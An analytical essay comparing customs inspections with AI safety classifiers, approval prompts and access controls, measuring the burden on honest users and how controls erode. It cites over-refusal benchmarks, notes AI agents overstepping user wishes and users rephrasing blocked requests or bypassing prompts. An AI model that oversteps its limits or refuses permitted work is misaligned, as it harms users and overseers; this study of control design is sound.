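# How the burden of safety controls on honest users affects whether the controls last

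## What oversight friction is and how inspections work

Oversight friction is the delay, refusal, cost or suspicion that a control imposes on people who are using a system legitimately. A legitimate user is anyone whose purpose the control's designers did not mean to stop, such as an exporter with accurate papers, a patient asking an AI model about a blood test, or a security engineer probing her own employer's network. Any control meant to find a few offenders among many users produces some friction, because the people who run it cannot tell in advance who the offenders are. Customs agencies have long faced this problem and keep records of it, including which shipments officers opened and how long the goods waited. AI developers now face a similar problem because they have put automatic checks in front of their most capable models.

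### One shipment leaving Uruguay

Volpe Martincus, Carballo and Graziano (2015), in *Customs*, studied every export from Uruguay between 2002 and 2011 and described the route exported goods take. Uruguay inspects some exports to enforce taxes on a few products (including raw hides, taxed at 5% in those years), to check exporters' claims for tax refunds, and to find illegal trade.

The firm hires a customs broker, who files an electronic declaration. The customs agency validates it and almost immediately sends back a number and a date. When the goods reach the port, airport or border crossing, the broker puts the printed declaration in an envelope with a sworn statement, the invoice, the bill of lading and any certificates. The broker then asks the agency which channel the shipment will go through.

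The agency's computer system uses the declaration to estimate how likely a shipment is to break the rules, and chooses which shipments to examine based on that estimate. This is called risk-based inspection. A shipment assigned to the green channel leaves without a check. If it is assigned to the red channel, officers verify both the documents and the merchandise. The agency keeps its statistical model secret, but customs officials and specialists told Volpe Martincus and colleagues that an export's channel depends on the exporting firm and the combination of product and destination, and is otherwise random. The researchers tested this and found that, after accounting for firm, product and destination, neither a shipment's value nor the channel assigned last time helped predict its channel. Two honest shipments that are alike in every respect the agency scores can therefore be treated quite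 differently on the same day.

About 15.2% of transactions were assigned to the red channel over the decade. That share is the inspection rate, the proportion of shipments that officers physically examine. Green shipments always cleared on the day the broker requested a channel. Some red shipments did too, but others took far longer, and in 2011 customs processing took anywhere from 1 to 31 days. Honest traders lose time between the request for a channel and the release of the goods. Dwell time, the usual measure in ports, is broader because it covers the whole stay in a port or customs area before release, including handling unrelated to inspection. After release, the firm loads its goods, the broker sends a last message with the final weight, quantity and value, and the agency compares the papers once more. This final check doesn't delay the shipment because the goods have already left.

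Exporters cause some of the delays themselves. Shipments took longer to clear when officers found an irregularity, such as a mismatch between documents and cargo. But when Volpe Martincus and colleagues excluded those shipments, the overall pattern of delays hardly changed, so irregularities cannot explain most of it. The researchers also found that delays reduced firms' later exports, especially to newer buyers. A foreign buyer whose order arrives late often cannot tell whether the seller or the customs agency was at fault.

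Other countries sort trade in much the same way. The United States admitted about 30.4 million import entries in fiscal year 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection*. The U.S. customs agency divides importers into higher- and lower-risk pools so it can concentrate on the higher-risk group and speed up entry for the other.

### One request to an AI model

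Now suppose a programmer asks Claude Fable 5.1, a model that the AI company Anthropic released to the public in 2026, to tidy up a large body of code. Safety classifiers examine the exchange before the model replies and again as it writes. These are smaller AI systems that judge whether a request, answer or action should be blocked. They check every request, so this stage is like scoring declarations rather than opening crates. They also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

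If no classifier fires, the programmer notices nothing. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its early data showed that no classifier fired in more than 95% of sessions. When one does fire, the system usually sends the blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called a fallback. The programmer sees a notice and the name of the model that wrote the answer. The conversation stays with the weaker model until she switches back, which may set off the same classifier because the original request is still in the conversation. She can also edit the message and retry, or report a mistake. Anthropic charges separately for the weaker model's answer, and in some categories, including biology, it also bills for a request that it blocked before producing any output.

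She loses mostly quality, along with some time and a little money. it-daily's *False Positives* collects similar complaints about Fable 5, including one that the system would scan source code for unused lines only after switching to the older model. Anthropic had expected something like this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier to counter a reported way around the safeguards, and warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

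Classifiers block some probably harmless requests on purpose, to miss fewer harmful ones. These requests make up the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A customs agency would do something similar if it opened every crate from a port where most shippers are honest.

Three other kinds of control place the burden elsewhere. An approval prompt asks a person to authorise an AI agent's next action, such as running a command or changing a file. The user does the inspecting, and each prompt interrupts her. Stored logs are records of prompts and outputs that the provider keeps and searches for misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days for the company's most capable models, on the ground that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Storage can be a burden even for customers whose requests no classifier ever blocks,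 such as a bank or hospital, which may need the provider to store none of its prompts and outputs (zero data retention). Verified access means lighter restrictions for users whose identity and purpose have been checked. Anthropic's newest pair of models works this way, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying system. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Honest applicants have to complete paperwork and wait.

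### Two kinds of mistake

A false positive is a harmless case that a control stops or flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it lets through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of a classifier that replaces approval prompts, defines the false-positive rate as the share of benign actions that the classifier blocks and the false-negative rate as the share of dangerous actions that it allows.

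One rate is a fraction of all harmless cases and the other is a fraction of all harmful ones. A person who has just been stopped would probably ask for a different number, the share of stopped people who had done anything wrong. That share depends on how common wrongdoing is. When offenders are rare, a small fraction of honest users is still larger than the whole group of offenders. Almost everyone the control stops is then innocent, even if the control is quite accurate. The people running it will therefore hear mainly from innocent people with good reason to complain, while no one writes in to defend it, because the attacks it prevented have no victims.

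Companies do not always use the term "false positive" this way. In its safety documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as blocked uses that a classifier "is not intended to block". Companies pay penetration testers to break into their own systems, and Anthropic put this work in a category called high-risk dual use. It said that it expected to block such requests on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to "known good actors". Under Anthropic's definition, blocking a penetration tester is not a false positive, because the classifier worked as designed. But she is still a legitimate user with a harmless purpose, so a measure of friction has to include her.

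### How a control weakens

A control can fail to survive in at least six ways.

- Repeal. The authority withdraws the control outright, as the US government did on 30 June 2026 when it lifted export controls that it had placed on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 eighteen days earlier.
- Repeated waiver. The rule stays on the books while officials keep postponing it or excusing people from it. US law requires customs to scan all maritime cargo, and the Congressional Research Service noted in 2015 that the responsible secretary had extended the deadline for a further two years.
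- A looser threshold. The control keeps its name and its place in the process, but its operators ask for stronger signs of danger before they stop anything.
- Careless performance. People go through every step without paying attention. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure does not prove carelessness by itself. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent puts to them, which suggests that they read the plans rather more closely.
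- Bypass. Users find a way round. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions, on Anthropic's figures, start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.
- Departure. Users take their business to a supplier without the control, which can remain as strict as ever and cover fewer and fewer people.

One form can lead to another. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that the company relaxed its 30-day rule less than three months after introducing it, following pushback from business customers and a month after its rival OpenAI announced a way to monitor use without keeping prompts. Anthropic had at least some reason to worry that customers would leave. "Drops" is a little strong, because in November 2026 Anthropic still listed 30 days as the default. It described zero retention as a temporary option for eligible customers until a system is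 ready that lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves. That option is a waiver in the terms above, and whether it ends on time is a fair test of the whole arrangement.

### Erosion and refinement

Relaxing a control can either erode it or refine it. Erosion weakens the control, in its rules or in practice, without evidence that the risk has fallen. Refinement lowers false positives without letting more harm through. Both feel the same to honest users, because the control bothers them less either way. The two differ only in how the control handles harmful cases, which honest users never see, so telling them apart requires both the false positive rate and the rate of missed harmful cases.

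The Claude Code classifier shows how misleading it can be to report only the share of harmless actions blocked. It works in two stages: a fast filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower check of whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, Anthropic found that the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and the full pipeline only 0.4%. But on a separate set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the full pipeline missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. The second stage reduced wrongful blocks mostly through better judgement, but partly by letting more overstepping through. Fifty-two cases is a small sample (17% is about nine actions), so the size of the increase in misses is uncertain, but misses also rose on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

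Outsiders rarely learn both how much a change reduces friction and how much harmful use the control still catches. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% and that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no figure for "generally". The change may well be a refinement, since the original classifier blocked nearly all biology, including questions about lab results, and there was plenty of harmless material to release, but an outside assessor cannot confirm this.

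Changes in what a safeguard restricts also make intervention counts harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said Claude Code users should expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because the model could now help find software vulnerabilities, though not write code exploiting them. Some of that reduction comes from greater precision and some from a decision that a formerly restricted activity is acceptable. Supporting that decision is Anthropic's earlier argument that where many available models can find a flaw, defenders gain from letting one more model find and fix it. Whether dropping the restriction counts as erosion therefore depends on evidence about the risk, which a lower intervention count does not provide.

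### The claim and its rivals

The claim to be tested is that friction on honest users causes controls to erode. On this account, burdened users complain, lobby, work around the control or leave, and whoever runs the control relaxes it even though the danger is as great as before. If this is right, relaxations should follow increases in the burden, go first to the people who bore most of it or could most easily leave, and come without new evidence about risk. Controls should also last longer when they burden users less than others of equal value.

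A control may disappear for three main reasons other than its burden on honest users. It may never have worked, in which case its record of catching offenders should have been poor from the start. The risk may have changed, in which case the authority should have evidence of the change from before it relaxed the control. Or the control may have been a bargaining tool, which its owner gives up once the other side concedes something. Complaints do not distinguish between these explanations, partly because some people find controls too strict while others find them too lax. The Congressional Research Service recorded importers who found US customs rules too burdensome and, at the same time, legislators frustrated that most containers went unscanned.

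The eighteen days of export controls on Fable 5 show how hard it can be to separate the effect of friction from other reasons a control ends. The order barred foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. That is about as much friction as a control can produce, which fits the main claim. But Anthropic also reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities that had prompted the order, which suggests that the restriction withheld little from an attacker. By the time the controls ended, the company had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so the risk had arguably changed. On the day the government lifted the controls, the company also committed to giving officials expanded early access to future models, which is roughly what a successful bargain would look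 like. All of this comes from Anthropic's own account, and a fair test would also need the government's reasons.

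## Measuring the burden on honest users

To tell whether a control's burden on honest users weakens it, researchers must first measure that burden, and complaints are a poor measure. Some people give up without complaining, and those who do complain may blame the control for a delay that something else caused. Customs researchers have better evidence, because customs and port systems record when each step happened. AI evaluators mostly have refusal rates, which are easier to collect than these timing records but harder to interpret.

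### What a delay costs an exporter

Simply comparing exporters who waited a long time at customs with those who did not would be misleading. Large shipments may take longer to check, so long delays would go with high exports and seem less harmful than they are. Badly run firms may file poor paperwork and also lose customers for other reasons, which would make the harm from delays look too large.

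Random assignment deals with both problems. If chance alone decides which of two similar exporters is inspected, as it often did in Uruguay, a later difference in their sales is probably due to the inspection.

Volpe Martincus and colleagues divided ten years of exports into flows, each consisting of one firm's sales of one product to one country. They then estimated this equation for changes from one year to the next:

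change in ln(exports) = α × change in ln(median delay) + firm-year effects + product-destination-year effects + error

The firm-year effects control for anything that affected the whole firm that year, such as a change of management. The product-destination-year effects do the same for a whole market, such as when a country raises a tariff. The coefficient α is roughly the percentage change in exports for each 1% increase in delay. The researchers estimated it with instrumental variables, using only the variation in delay explained by assignment to inspection. They obtained −0.38, so a 10% increase in delay reduced exports by 3.8%. In a version of the equation with delay in days, one extra day reduced exports by 11.4%.

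Without the instrument, the estimated fall was only 1.8%. The researchers suggest that larger shipments take longer to verify, which would hide some of the harm, but their daily tests found little relation between a shipment's value and its delay.

A delay reduces what the firm sells later in the year. It cannot shrink the delayed order, because the buyer has already placed it. Delays did not reduce flows whose first shipment left in December, when the year was almost over. The researchers also ran the analysis as if each flow's first delay had happened a year earlier, and found no effect, as one would expect if the delays caused the fall.

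The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A firm that exports every day has about the expected share of its goods inspected each year, so chance explains little of its delay. Restricting the sample to flows with five shipments or fewer, where chance matters most, reduced the estimated fall from 3.8% to 2.2%. One estimate for flows with their first delay was 6.3%.

Firms lost sales mainly by shipping less often and to fewer buyers. In the simpler estimates without the instrument, 10% more delay meant 1.6% fewer shipments and 0.6% fewer buyers, while prices barely moved. Sales to buyers who had dealt with the firm for up to three years fell by 2.0%, compared with 1.1% for older customers. The margins of error overlap, so this gap is only suggestive, but it is plausible because the older customers had more experience against which to judge one late delivery. They had received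 almost a hundred shipments from the firm on average, compared with about nine for the newer buyers. Sales fell by 6.4% for goods sent by air and 2.1% for goods sent by sea, probably because firms pay for air freight when delivery is urgent.

The burden also grew without anyone tightening the rules. Between 2003 and 2011, the median wait for an inspected shipment rose from two days to five. By 2011, a hiring freeze had left the agency with 30% fewer inspectors. Officers were not opening more shipments, and the number had fallen slightly since 2008. Across customs offices, a 10% cut in inspectors was associated with a 5.8% longer median wait. An official who tracked only the inspection rate would have missed the longer waits.

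Volpe Martincus and colleagues calculated that Uruguay's exports in 2011 would have been 5.9% higher if officers had released every inspected shipment within a day, a gain of more than six times the customs agency's annual budget. They also estimated that exports would have been 16.4% lower if officers had inspected every shipment and taken two days over each. Both figures are rough, and the second doesn't account for the possibility that exporters who expected an inspection would prepare better paperwork.

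### The price of a day

Trade economists sometimes express delay as a tariff to compare it with other costs. In *Time as a Trade Barrier*, Hummels and Schaur (2013) studied goods entering the United States by air and by sea, which is slower but cheaper. From how much extra traders paid for speed, they estimated that each day in transit costs as much as a tariff of 0.6% to 2.1% of the goods' value. Their earlier working paper put the top of the range at 2.3%, and the Uruguay study quotes that number.

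At the published rates, holding a $100,000 shipment for five days costs the equivalent of $3,000 to $10,500. This figure isn't comparable to Uruguay's 11.4%, which measures lost sales rather than the value of a day. The rates come from sailing times, which both parties can plan for, so an unexpected day in customs could well cost more. If an AI provider sells a version of its service that interrupts customers less but is otherwise the same, it could attempt a similar estimate from how much more customers pay for that version.

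### Separating the control from other delays

The Uruguay study timed only customs, but port statistics usually cover much more. *Endogenous Border Times* (Carballo, Graziano and colleagues, 2016) examined imports through Callao, Peru's main seaport, from 2007 to 2013. In 2013, unloading took 2 days on average, customs took 5, and preparing documents and storing the goods took 11. The importer largely decides how long that last stage takes.

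Importers have good reasons to leave goods in a port. An importer who has promised delivery on a certain date does not know how long unloading and customs will take. She pays for being late if she schedules too little time, and for extra container rental and financing if she schedules too much. She therefore adds some spare time, and when the goods clear early, they may sit in storage, which is cheap or free for the first few days, until her truck arrives. Faster customs would not immediately shorten that stay.

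The same behaviour makes surveys unreliable. Carballo and colleagues compared customs records with two World Bank sources. The average import time in 2010 was 21 days in one source and 24 in the other. A year later, the second source put it at 17 days. The customs records showed about 16 days in both 2007 and 2013. Respondents may have been reporting the time they set aside rather than the time officials took.

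Importers also hurry small urgent shipments through the port, which distorts simple comparisons. In those comparisons, 10% more time in unloading and customs appeared to reduce imports by 0.5%. When Carballo and colleagues instead used delays caused by port congestion and by assignment to inspection, they found that imports fell by 2.4%.

A delay may also have several causes at once. Hoffman, Rabé and Hartpence, in *Quantifying the relative contributions of customs, trade and ports to cargo time*, matched customs and terminal records for about 77,000 transactions, mostly from 2017, at a large East African port. Customs clearance and terminal handling happened in parallel, so whichever finished last determined the wait. For goods staying in the country, that was usually customs, which released them a median of seven days after the importer paid the port's bill. For goods in transit to neighbouring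 countries, customs had usually finished about a day before the bill was paid, and the terminal was the bottleneck. Officers inspected about three quarters of the import declarations but only six of roughly 18,000 transit declarations, so a transit trader who blamed customs inspections for a long wait would almost certainly have been wrong.

For ordinary imports, Hoffman and colleagues attributed 54% of the time to traders, 23% to customs and 23% to the port. But customs and the port caused some of the delay attributed to traders. Traders said in interviews that customs did not always list the documents it wanted in advance, so they had to answer one request after another. The port also refused to send bills electronically to foreign agents. Similarly, an AI company would cause some of the delay itself if it asked a researcher for proof of employment, then for a project description, then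 for a letter from her institution, and recorded the weeks in between as time spent waiting for the applicant.

The choice of starting point can reverse a result. At the East African port, importers could declare goods before the ship arrived to save time. From declaration to release, their goods took a median of 13.7 days, against 3.1 days for goods declared later, because the count for early declarations started sooner, often while the ship was still at sea. From unloading to release, the early group took 5.9 days and the late group 9.5.

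### How often AI models refuse honest work

AI benchmarks for refusal contain harmless requests, and evaluators count how many the system refuses. The results vary widely. The better benchmarks also contain harmful requests, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard, usually in an attached data file. One routine task asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The team ran 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools three times on every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than the concealed hazards.

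Most refusals came from filters that the providers run separately from the model. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (the correlation was 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues think this suggests that the same surface wording triggered refusals of both. A filter that reacts to the word "toxin" will block an antivenom researcher but miss a dangerous sequence in a file with an innocuous name.

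The test was hard for filters of this kind because its designers filled the routine tasks with alarming vocabulary and kept it out of the hazardous ones. Real attackers may be less careful about their wording, and most real biology sounds less alarming, so the results do not show that filters stop more honest people than dangerous ones in ordinary use. Wintermute and colleagues do not regard the routine tasks as perfectly safe. They treat a refusal of these tasks as a sign that a provider is stricter than the scientific journals that published the work. The models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are no longer the newest.

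Results from BioTIER, a question set from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, suggest a much lighter burden on honest users. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) report in *BioTIER* that 15 specialists wrote the 542 questions by hand and approved each one by consensus. The 144 "permit" questions are about ordinary biology or harmless topics close to dangerous ones. Models should refuse the other 398 when a member of the public asks them. SecureBio tested 52 models and reports in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that almost all of them answered almost every permitted question, and the worst answered 75%. On the questions that models should refuse, refusal rates ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%.

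The two benchmarks disagree partly because they define honest work differently. Of the 398 questions that BioTIER expects models to refuse, 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse, such as general methods for engineering viruses. Marshall and colleagues would let verified researchers have the answers. When a model refuses to answer one of these questions for an unverified virologist, BioTIER counts the refusal as a success, even though the virologist has lost the use of the model. Some of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal probably belong in this middle category. BioTIER therefore measures little of the burden on researchers who do this kind of work, and a reader who saw only its permit score could conclude that there was hardly any.

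The tasks also differ in length. BioTIER uses single questions, while an agent works through many steps, and one refusal may end the whole task. If a filter wrongly blocks each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that it blocks a task of n steps at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per step, a task of 50 steps has a 39% chance of being interrupted. Real steps are not independent, since a project that is blocked once is likely to be blocked again, but a small rate per request can still become a large rate per task.

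A model can refuse more dangerous requests without refusing many more harmless ones. SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more of the dangerous questions after Google added a filter, with no change on the permitted ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar balance. Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's dangerous questions, the second-highest rate among 13 models, and answered only slightly fewer of the harmless ones than the others did.

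A single refusal rate cannot distinguish a model that refuses selectively from one that refuses indiscriminately. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on biological research prompts, argues that refusal rate alone ranks models in the wrong order. It also notes that providers now compete on how rarely they refuse harmless requests, but that no shared evidence supports these claims for scientific work. A company can get almost any rate it wants by choosing which harmless requests to test.

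None of these tests estimates how many real users a control stops. To estimate this, an evaluator would need a sample of actual requests and someone to judge which were legitimate.

### Why the average is misleading

If a million honest users work with an AI system in a week and its controls stop 2% of them for 30 minutes each, 20,000 people lose a total of 10,000 hours. Averaged over all users, the loss is 36 seconds each, which seems negligible.

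Now suppose that 90% of the stops fall on 5% of the users, perhaps because they work in biology or computer security.

| Group | Honest users | Users stopped | Share stopped | Average loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Most affected 5% | 50,000 | 18,000 | 36% | 10.8 minutes |
| Everyone else | 950,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% | 4 seconds |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 36 seconds |

The total loss is the same, but a member of the affected group is about 170 times as likely to be stopped as anyone else. If each week's stops are independent, within four weeks the controls will have stopped 83% of that group at least once, and under 1% of the others. A specialist will soon find that most of her colleagues have been stopped too, while a manager who tries the system on his own email will not understand their complaints.

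The average can also improve while nothing gets better for the specialists. If another million people join and the controls never stop them, the overall rate halves to 1%, but the rate for specialists stays at 36%. The designer will hear just as many complaints as before and may wrongly decide that the specialists are exaggerating.

The 90% and 5% figures are invented, but there are signs that real refusals are uneven too. In tests by Wintermute and colleagues, the gap between refusals of routine work and refusals of hazards widened as the work moved to organisms that need stricter laboratory precautions. SecureBio found that most wrongly refused questions were close to the boundary with dangerous knowledge, and a biosecurity researcher may work on such questions all day. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions triggered no classifier, which is compatible with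 either an even or a very uneven burden.

### What to record

Reports of the average delay should also include its spread. Giving the share of users stopped, and then the median, 90th percentile and longest delays among them, is better than giving percentiles across all users. If a control stops only 2% of users, the median and even the 95th percentile across all users are zero. In Uruguay's data, too, most exports were not delayed.

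To measure a delay, the designer has to decide which events mark its start and end and who is responsible for each part of the wait. In *Government Analytics Using Customs Data*, a World Bank guide, Duhaut describes a common measure that runs from the assessment of a shipment to its clearance but excludes the time taken to pay taxes, because payment problems call for a different remedy. Duhaut also warns that an importer may submit the same shipment more than once, which creates duplicate entries. AI logs have the same problem. If a user rephrases a blocked request four times, the log contains five requests for one interrupted task, so counting requests would exaggerate how many people the control affects.

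The designer should break down stop rates by user group and choose the groups before looking at the results. Profession is a useful grouping where the provider knows it. Otherwise, the subject of the task, the customer's industry and the age of the account may be adequate substitutes. The designer should report newer accounts separately, because the Uruguay study found signs that delays do more damage to newer relationships. Each group needs enough cases to give a meaningful rate. A provider that cannot store customers' prompts may have to ask the customers to count the stops themselves.

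Abandoned work is the easiest part of the burden to miss, because a task that never resumes has no finishing time and is left out of the average delay. The 3.8% figure from Volpe Martincus and colleagues covers only export flows that continued, so they tested separately for flows that stopped and found that delays had ended some of them. In the tests by Wintermute and colleagues, about a tenth of the runs produced no usable result, and the team counted those runs as not blocked. An AI provider should record whether the user completed the task, switched to another model or gave up. People abandon tasks for many reasons, so the provider also needs the abandonment rate for similar tasks that were not interrupted. When it would accept the risk of either allowing or blocking a request, it could choose between them at random and compare what happened next, much as the researchers did in Uruguay.

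Time to correction requires two measurements, both starting at the wrongful stop: the time until the user can continue, and the time until the provider has changed the control so that it no longer stops people in the same position. A support team may release individual users quickly while the fault that keeps stopping them remains for months. Each record should include the version of the control that was running, because safeguards change often. SecureBio tracked four models from four developers for three months. One became much stricter, two became more permissive and one hardly changed.

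## Choosing how much to inspect

After an agency has measured how much inspections burden honest traders, it still has to decide how many are worth carrying out. More inspections interrupt more people but do not always increase compliance. Their effect on compliance depends largely on how well officers search and what other options dishonest traders have.

### When cheating stops paying

An importer who understates the value of her goods saves duty if nobody notices. She pays a penalty if officers choose her shipment and find the fraud. If she cares only about money and knows the odds, inspections deter her when

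inspection rate × detection rate × penalty > gain from cheating

The detection rate is the share of inspected dishonest shipments that officers recognise as dishonest. The penalty is everything a dishonest shipper loses if officers catch her.

Suppose cheating saves a shipper $2,000. If one agency inspects 42% of shipments but recognises only a fifth of the frauds it inspects, it catches her 8.4% of the time, and the penalty has to exceed about $23,800 to deter her. If a second agency inspects only 12% but recognises four fifths of the frauds, it catches her 9.6% of the time, and a penalty of about $20,800 is enough. The second agency deters slightly more while opening fewer than a third as many shipments. These detection rates are invented, and agencies seldom know their actual rates.

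Inspections delay honest importers but may have little chance of finding undeclared goods. *Cargo Imports* (1986), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that most physical examinations of imported cargo were superficial. Inspectors usually looked at one or two packages from the most accessible part of the shipment. They often let people from outside the agency choose the goods to examine, and they usually did not check the quantity. If five boxes in a hundred contain undeclared goods, an officer who opens two at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the importer has put those five at the back and the officer opens two at the front, the chance is zero.

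GAO blamed a lack of specific guidelines and the high volume of goods. Volume matters because it links the first two terms of the condition, the inspection rate and the detection rate. If an agency doubles its inspection rate from 10% to 20% with the same staff, and the detection rate drops from 60% to 25% because officers are rushing, the chance of catching a cheat falls from 6% to 5%. A practitioner writing in WCO News' *Point of View* argues similarly against inspecting everything, which some container-scanning laws require, because each check becomes less intensive, officers make more mistakes, and normally law-abiding traders start looking for ways round the controls.

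*Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Madagascar that tested the number of checks separately from their quality. For 14 weeks from October 2018, the customs agency randomly chose some high-risk declarations to receive detailed comments about the risk, and tagged others to warn inspectors that managers would review their work. Inspectors sent the tagged shipments through the scanner more often, but found no more fraud and collected no more revenue. Among declarations that did not already have expert advice on prices, the comments raised reports of fraud by 3.1 percentage points and taxes collected by 1 point. The price advice, which came from an outside company, raised findings of fraud by 21.7 points.

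The comments and the price advice provided better information, but both made traders wait longer for clearance. Both also had less effect on revenue where more money was at stake, which Chalendard and colleagues attribute to corruption. Only 6% of the inspectors they surveyed thought the agency punished unethical behaviour appropriately. The monitoring might have worked better at another time, since the experiment followed a period of strikes and overlapped with a presidential election. But a manager who judges reviewers by how many flagged cases they open could easily get the same result, with reviewers opening more cases and finding no more misuse.

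For AI safety classifiers, the inspection rate is 100%, and the penalty is usually the weak term. A person whose request is blocked often loses only that answer and can try again in different words. If the penalty is close to zero, so is the left side of the condition, however accurate the classifier is. The classifier still prevents the harm it recognises, but it does little to discourage people from trying. Closing their accounts adds little deterrence where a new account is free.

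### Fewer inspections in Albania

Albania's customs agency physically inspected 42% of import shipments in 2007 and 12% in 2012. The World Bank's *Does trade facilitation facilitate trade?*, a summary by one of the economists who studied the reform, explains that the agency had adopted risk-based inspection. The agency predicted risk from details such as the trading firms, the country of origin and the declared cargo, and often checked only the documents for low-risk shipments. It also needed legal changes, new information technology and staff training.

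Much of the pressure for reform came from the European Union, which Albania wanted to join and which required it to manage trade better. The EU also provided money and technical help. The agency therefore had another strong reason to change, so the fall in inspections is weak evidence that burdened users cause controls to weaken.

Comparing imports before and after the reform could mislead, because the agency mostly stopped inspecting shipments it considered safe, and trade in those goods may have been growing anyway. The researchers therefore used import records from 2007 to 2012 to isolate nearly random changes in inspection, and estimated how imports responded to them.

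In the working-paper version of *Trade effects of customs reform*, Fernandes, Hillberry and Mendoza Alcantara (2015) compared shipments into Albania that had at least a 50% chance of inspection with those that had a lower chance. Moving from the first group to the second reduced the expected median time in customs by 7% and raised the value of imports by 7%. They calculated that the reform was worth about as much to importers as a cut of 0.36 percentage points in the average tariff, a saving of about $12 million in 2012, or $4.33 per Albanian.

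*Trade Effects of Customs Reform* (Fernandes, Hillberry and Mendoza Alcántara, 2021), the published version of the working paper, again found that fewer inspections significantly increased imports. The working paper had attributed this growth to the shorter time in customs, but in the published version the effect was "virtually independent" of changes in clearance time and in uncertainty about it. Inspections may burden traders in ways that timing records don't capture, such as having to unpack the goods or send someone to attend. If so, an agency that measures only delay will underestimate the burden. The Uruguayan estimates depend on the assumption that inspections reduce exports only by delaying them, so they overstate the effect of delay if inspections reduce exports in other ways too.

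Fernandes and colleagues found no compelling evidence that importers evaded more tax after inspections fell. Revenue from tariffs and other border taxes rose in proportion to the declared value of imports. If importers had started passing off taxed goods as untaxed ones, revenue would probably have grown more slowly than declared value. This comparison is less useful for detecting importers who understated their prices, because understating prices lowers both declared value and revenue.

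The researchers suggest that evasion may not have increased because most of Albania's imports were tariff-free. Most importers had little to gain from cheating, so a lower chance of inspection was still enough to deter them. The World Bank summary concludes that other governments will probably have more success with such a reform if they reduce tariffs first. By the same reasoning, Albania is a better guide to AI controls on minor misuse than to controls on weapons research, where a determined person may have a lot to gain.

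With that reservation, the reform seems to have refined the controls rather than weakened them. Albanian Customs' *Green Book 2025* (2025) describes further work during 2024 to move more companies into the green channel and to process red-channel declarations faster.

### A plan that officers did not follow

In what is now North Macedonia, the food safety and animal health agency also adopted risk-based sampling of imports. In *An evaluation of border management reforms in a technical agency*, Fernandes, Hillberry and Mendoza Alcantara (2017) found that officers at the border departed substantially from the plan, and they found little evidence that the agency had become better at choosing risky shipments. Trade may have grown a little, but they could not firmly link the growth to the reform.

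The agency hardly tried risk-based sampling, so this does not show that the method fails. Hillberry, Fernandes and Alcántara concluded in *Trade Facilitation Reform* that agencies of this kind need to manage data better. Officers cannot target risky shipments without usable records of which shipments broke the rules. The problem seems to have lasted, because the European Commission was later still asking the country to strengthen the agency's capacity for data analysis, according to MIA's *EC*.

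The two countries' reforms differed in practice, though their official plans were much the same. For the same reason, an assessor of an AI control should ask for a log of the cases that reviewers actually examined and compare it with the procedure they were supposed to follow.

### When evaders change route

Tightening a check can also fail because evaders can switch to another way of avoiding it. In the Philippines, private inspectors examined imports from some countries before the goods left for Manila. Shipments declared at under $5,000 were exempt, so smugglers split large shipments into small batches or understated their value. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November, without warning.

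Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, compared imports from the nine countries covered by the inspections with imports from other countries to estimate what would have happened without the new rule. The share of imports arriving in shipments worth $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points more for the inspected countries than for the others. But the share going to export processing zones, where manufacturers could bring in materials free of duty and without these inspections, rose by 2.7 points more. For all the routes Yang could observe combined, the estimated change was an increase of 1 point, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

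Some of these importers may have switched only to avoid the delay of an inspection. Yang tested this by comparing products. Importers who only wanted to avoid delay would have had no particular reason to switch when tariffs were high, but trade shifted into the zones more for products with higher tariffs and import volumes. Some of the switching may still have been legal, because a manufacturer could relocate to a zone and qualify for the exemption.

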